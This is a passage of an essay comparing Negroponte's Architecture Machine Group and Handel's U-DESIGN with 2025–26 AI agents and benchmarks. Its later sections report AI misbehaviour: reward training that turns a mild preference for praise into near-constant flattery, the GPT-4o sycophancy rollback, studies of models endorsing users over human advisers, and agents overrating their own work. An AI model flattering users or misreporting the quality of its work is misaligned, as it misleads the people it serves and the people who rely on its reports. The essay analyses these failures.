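Steven Handel, a student in the group who thanked both Negroponte and Weinzapfel for their help, made the most practical case against the machine as problem-solver. His master's thesis, *A Computer-Aided Participatory Design System* (Handel, 1975), reported that no problem-solving program for architectural design had gained any use in the "real world". This may be slightly too sweeping, since the Boston firm Perry Dean & Stewart had its own interactive system for design work by 1971. But Handel knew the MIT programs first-hand, and he explained why they had failed.

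His main example was IMAGE, which Timothy Johnson and Weinzapfel had developed at MIT to lay out floor plans. The user specified relationships, such as which rooms should be close together, and the program moved rectangles around until it reached the best compromise it could find. It often missed solutions that were obvious to the user. Handel compared the search to climbing hills while sensing only the immediate slope. The program climbs until every direction leads down, then stops, even if there is a higher hill nearby.

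IMAGE was also unpleasant to work with. Users gave an order, waited through a long calculation and then gave another order, which kept interrupting their creative thinking. They also started to think in the program's terms. Handel observed that if the program could not represent materials, its users did not consider materials either. This is his most worrying finding, because a persuasive partner could narrow a designer's thinking in the same way without anyone noticing.

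Handel wanted the computer to serve "less as a problem solver than as a drawing aide and critical advisor". In his program, U-DESIGN, the user arranged the rooms while the computer used its idle time to test the arrangement. It started the tests on its own and displayed the results without interrupting the user.

One test checked whether the requested connections could fit on a single floor. Five rooms, each with a door directly into all the others, would need 10 connections. A diagram of *n* points, where *n* is at least three, can have at most 3*n* − 6 lines if none of them cross, so five rooms on one floor can have at most 9. Rearranging the rooms can't fix this, so the user has to give up a door or add a staircase. The warning can save an afternoon of work, even for a user who hadn't suspected a problem.

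A second test moved the rooms on the screen. For each broken requirement, the program calculated how far a room would have to move to satisfy it, then averaged these distances and moved the room by the result. Suppose a kitchen must move 6 feet east to touch the dining room and 2 feet west to be close enough to the garage, and the user has fixed both rooms in place. The average is (6 − 2) ÷ 2 = 2 feet east. After that move, the kitchen needs to go 4 feet east and 4 feet west. The average is now zero, so it stops with both requirements unmet. Handel expected rooms in conflict to keep jostling, and in his photographed example a patio and a bedroom squeeze the dining room between them. But he conceded that movement alone often failed to identify a problem, and wanted to add a running written list of the worst violations.

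Handel described U-DESIGN as only the skeleton of a system. It had no walls or doors and only rectangular rooms, and its light pen was about as blunt as a finger. In the photographed session, the user forgot the living room and added it partway through. The program's tests could not have caught the omission because none of them looked for missing rooms. Groisser would probably have asked about it.

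Handel still called the computer a "partner", and his design kept the best part of Negroponte's idea, a machine that acts without waiting for orders. He gave up trying to infer unstated intentions, but he avoided the danger of the "bootlicker", because a test for crossing lines gives the same result whether or not the architect likes it.

The disagreement had been going on inside the group for some time. Weinzapfel recalled that while he was making IMAGE calculate construction costs and heating requirements in the background, Negroponte told him that this was nice but that he wanted a tool that interacted with the human. Weinzapfel's 1971 thesis on testing had noted that architects sometimes ignore a requirement on purpose while they look for a direction, which was a difficulty for both men. An immediate warning about the requirement may be correct and still ruin the search. Handel's quiet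 signals on the screen were a sensible response, though he had no trial with practising architects to show that they worked.

### What the hardware did, and what historians made of it

By the mid-1970s Negroponte had much of the equipment he had imagined in 1970. His group had built its computer from inexpensive parts, some of them homemade. But in the introduction to *Soft Architecture Machines* he admitted to "nagging doubts about what constitutes a good experiment". All too often, he wrote, the group worked on better operating systems, fancier graphics and more reliable hardware while "begging the major issues" of how people make architecture and what makes up intelligence. He described the setbacks as overwhelming, but continued because he thought giving up would have worse consequences.

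In *Misfits and architecture machines*, Steenson calls the Architecture Machine "perhaps a failure of its own success", which is generous but accurate about the equipment. Better tablets and displays gave the group results to show, but no way to tell whether a machine had understood anybody.

Her book, *Architectural Intelligence* (Steenson, 2017), places Negroponte with Christopher Alexander, Cedric Price and Richard Saul Wurman, architects who turned to information and computing and began to wonder whether their work was still architecture, or something opposed to it. On this reading, the group matters for its influence on how people design and use computers, whether or not it ever helped anyone design a better house. Van Ameijde, in *Data-driven Urban Design*, takes the group's hopes for participation more seriously than Cardoso Llach does. He points out that many of the organisations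 collecting data for "smart city" systems, which track how people move about, have no connection with those who make urban policy, even though these systems may look like Negroponte's vision come true.

Steenson did not think the failures had settled the matter. She wrote in the blog post that computer-aided design systems now do what we ask and never suggest a layout of their own, while programs that try to be expert guess wrong and get in the way. But she wondered whether designers had discarded something valuable along with what had failed, since a system that surprised and challenged them might lead to things they would never have imagined.

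## The dispute in the light of AI in 2025 and 2026

URBAN5's conversations were limited to ten-foot cubes. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can carry on a conversation about a staircase, a lease or a family quarrel over the spare room. Its makers train it to predict the next words in a very large collection of text, then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. It can also work as an agent, operating other software through many steps without a person directing each one. Such a model can easily interpret "Get undressed" differently in a doctor's office and in the back seat of a car. Dreyfus thought nobody could program that kind of context. In a sense nobody programmed it into these models, because they learned it from text.

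Negroponte admitted in 1975 that machine learning had lost credibility. It has since turned out to work, but not in the form he had in mind. His machine would have learned mainly in one architect's office, whereas today's models learn mostly from huge shared datasets before any architect uses them. Some keep notes about a user, but these add little to what the model learned from everybody else. A model may have more information about kitchens than any architect, but none about the family that wants one. Negroponte preferred local machines. In 2019 he described a doorknob that would recognise its owner with the help of other devices, without going back to a "central black-box server".

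The resemblance doesn't show that Negroponte influenced the people who built these models. In *The Relationship Between AI and Architecture*, a 2023 conversation with Steenson, Walsh jokes that the relationship is old enough to receive social security, but its age doesn't show that the early work led to today's models.

### Design work without a dialogue

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do the work of paid freelancers. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for paying clients. Each agent received the brief and the files, and three human evaluators compared its result with the professional's. The agent passed if a majority judged that a reasonable client would have accepted its work as at least equally good.

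In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% in the results released with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best score rose from 6 projects to about 99 in thirteen months. Some of the rise came from better test conditions. For the Fable 5 test, the Center allowed up to 24 hours per project and supplied more than 30 professional applications.

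Few of the projects involve buildings. Neurohive's news article *Remote Labor Index* puts architecture at 7% of the index, 3D modelling at 12%, graphic design at 11% and product design at 6%. Architecture therefore accounts for about 17 of the 240 projects, and an agent could fail all of them and still score 93%. Although the overall score is good evidence that agents can do a lot of skilled work, it is only weak evidence that they can design a house.

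In one of the architectural projects, the client supplied a scanned plan of a flat, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean floor plan, six furniture layouts and three bathroom designs. The Center for AI Safety found that newer models drew more accurate plans and that Fable 5's were the best, though still not acceptable as finished work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied a handsome picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a misshapen block with no surface materials.

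The earliest agents had made a related mistake, producing a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Sutherland's master description would have prevented both mistakes, because every picture would have come from the same model. An image generator can make a convincing picture of a room without any such description, which leaves nothing to measure or test.

The index also leaves out dialogue, the part of design that mattered most to Negroponte. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client, and they told the agents, "Do not ask any questions." An agent takes an order and returns files, as Coons's "slave" would have done. A high score would show that a machine could do much of the creative work Coons reserved for people, but not that it could persuade an architect to drop a bad idea.

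Research on architects who use AI doesn't settle this either. El Moussaoui (2025), in *Architectural practice process and artificial intelligence*, reviewed published studies, more than 70 AI tools and online videos of architects at work, but ran no trial of his own. He found AI in use from the first concept to construction drawings, though most of the tools made images or analysed data. He also cites research finding that earlier CAD programs helped engineers visualise designs but sometimes narrowed their thinking and made them settle on a design too early. Handel had noticed much the same thing with IMAGE.

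El Moussaoui uses Negroponte's vocabulary when he says architects should treat AI as a "collaborative partner". But he divides the labour as Coons did, giving the machine the quantitative work and leaving the qualitative and creative work to the architect.

### What the client meant

Mazeika and colleagues ran into the problem of intention when they marked the projects. They tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy one and still fall short of professional standards, so they had evaluators judge each piece of work as a whole. This supports Negroponte's view that a list of criteria doesn't capture what somebody wants.

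Their solution left out the individual, however. The evaluators had to think like a "reasonable client" so that their own preferences would not affect the result. The brief for the flat lists a kitchen, a living room, a veranda and three other habitable rooms, and leaves the final furniture layout to the designer, but it contains no information about who will live there. A good architect would ask, because a resident might work at home or use a wheelchair, and a different one of the six layouts would then be best.

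A similar gap may help explain why strong models can disappoint inside an organisation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Office work probably depends more on unwritten expectations than work from a freelance brief does, though it may also be harder.

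OpenAI has moved towards Negroponte's position, at least as an aim. In October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised its public description of how its models should behave and made faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Under the new version, models should serve what people value, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that. There can be exceptions, such as a client who asks for a bigger window but really wants more light. A model that follows the principle would mention that a skylight is another option and let the client choose.

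The models must also stay within OpenAI's firm boundaries. Publishing these boundaries partly answers Cardoso Llach's objection that a machine can hide the people behind it, because users can read whose rules apply, though they can't change them.

*UserBench* (Qian et al., 2025) tested whether models could find out what a user wants. Simulated travellers began with vague goals and revealed their preferences bit by bit, so the model had to ask good questions before recommending anything. On average, the models' answers fitted everything the traveller wanted only 20% of the time, and even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking. The models date from 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to what Fable 5.2 can do, and a simulated traveller is easier to study than a family planning a kitchen. But *UserBench* gives models a reason to ask questions, which the Remote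 Labor Index does not.

### A reward selector with many teachers

Negroponte worried that his reward selector would turn the machine into a "bootlicker". The training of modern language models includes something very similar. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

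This process can amplify a slight preference for flattery. Suppose a model can either praise a car park or point out that it blocks the fire engine, and people choose the praise 60% of the time. The formula then scores the praise higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Because training always favours the higher score, a model without other constraints would end up praising the car park almost always, rather than 60% of the time. Developers therefore add other rewards and limits to counter this effect.

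The main difference from 1969 is how many people train the machine. Negroponte's selector would have learned from one architect for years, so a vain one could have ruined it. A reward model combines the choices of many people, so one person has little effect on it, but a mistake in training affects every user at once.

OpenAI made such a mistake with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become much too agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that its combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company's measurements looked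 good and it went ahead. None of its release tests checked specifically for sycophancy. Negroponte had proposed his secret simulations to fill much the same gap.

User ratings are a poor safeguard against sycophancy because people like agreement. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more than human advisers did. They also ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people, one of which had participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who dealt with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A reward selector would have counted all this as success. The experiments concerned personal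 conflicts, not buildings, but architects may respond similarly when defending their own designs.

One remedy is to have a second machine argue with the first. The Center for AI Safety noticed that agents overrated their own work, so it added an independent critic agent. The critic opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for revision until it passed or the budget ran out. The results improved. This comes closer to Groisser's unreserved criticism than anything the Architecture Machine Group built. But neither agent argues with the client, who may have asked for the wrong thing.

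The critic also has to recognize good work. The Center built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, for which it passed about as many projects as human evaluators did. But it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.25% and 8.33%, respectively. The judge still ranked the models correctly, so it could be used to compare them but not to decide whether work was good enough. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shape, and today's agents are still weak at operating such software. Handel's test for crossing lines did not have this weakness, but it could detect only crossing lines.

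### Who gets the credit, and who takes the blame

By Negroponte's reasoning, an agent on the Remote Labor Index has a fair claim to authorship of its successful designs, because the client describes the result and the agent has to find the method. Architects disagree about how much this should worry them.

In *If AI can do most of what we think an architect does*, published in the magazine Dezeen, the architect Piers Taylor (2026) argues that the profession should stop defending authorship. He says the usual reaction to AI is to find the tasks that machines can't yet do and protect them, which he calls "absolutely the wrong response". He argues that architects held on more tightly to authorship as they lost control over how buildings get made, and that AI has exposed how weak that position is. He thinks they have spent decades confusing producing drawings and images with architectural intelligence.

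El Moussaoui's position is close to the one Taylor attacks. He accepts that AI can optimise a design for cost or efficiency, but holds that aesthetic value, cultural significance and emotional impact remain a human domain, and that current AI cannot replace an architect's judgement. This argument gets weaker as the machines improve, and the journal had accepted his article by December 2024, before any agent had attempted the Remote Labor Index. His point about the senses will last longer. Image generators reproduce how a building looks, but the people inside also hear, touch and smell it, as with the bread on the stairs that Friedman's graphs couldn't record. He and Taylor agree that making attractive pictures is not enough to justify a profession.

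The profession could also survive even if many of its members lost their jobs. El Moussaoui cites a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could affect 37% of architecture and engineering. He offers CAD as reassurance, saying it made architects more capable without replacing them. But he also describes part of what happened to Coons's draftsmen. Small practices with CAD began to rival much larger ones, he writes, and large companies shrank drastically or went out of business.

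Responsibility may be a better basis than authorship for the architect's role. The brief for the flat describes the dimensions as "design intent" and requires the contractor to verify them all on site. An agent can now draw the bathroom, but if the new toilet doesn't fit, somebody else has to pay to move it. The agent loses nothing if the drawing is wrong, so it can't share the risks as Negroponte had hoped.

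### Negroponte's later remarks

Negroponte has shown surprisingly little curiosity about the new machines. In Corporate Board Member's *MIT Media Lab Founder On 30 Years Of Being Digital*, an interview about his 1995 bestseller, he said of ChatGPT, "I've never opened it in my life." The interviewer recalled that a New York Times reviewer of the book had asked whether people wanted "slave machines organizing our lives". The charge was odd, because Negroponte had spent his early career arguing against treating machines as slaves.

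Negroponte's lack of interest is easier to understand given his recollection in 2019 that making computers easier to use had held his group's attention in the long run. By that measure chat programs are very successful, since anyone who can type can use one. He told Corporate Board Member that general artificial intelligence was "certainly getting there", but that his own interest had been in the part "nobody really worried about", such as humour. He said he might try ChatGPT that night and would send a note if it made a huge impact, but no note had arrived by the time the interview was published.
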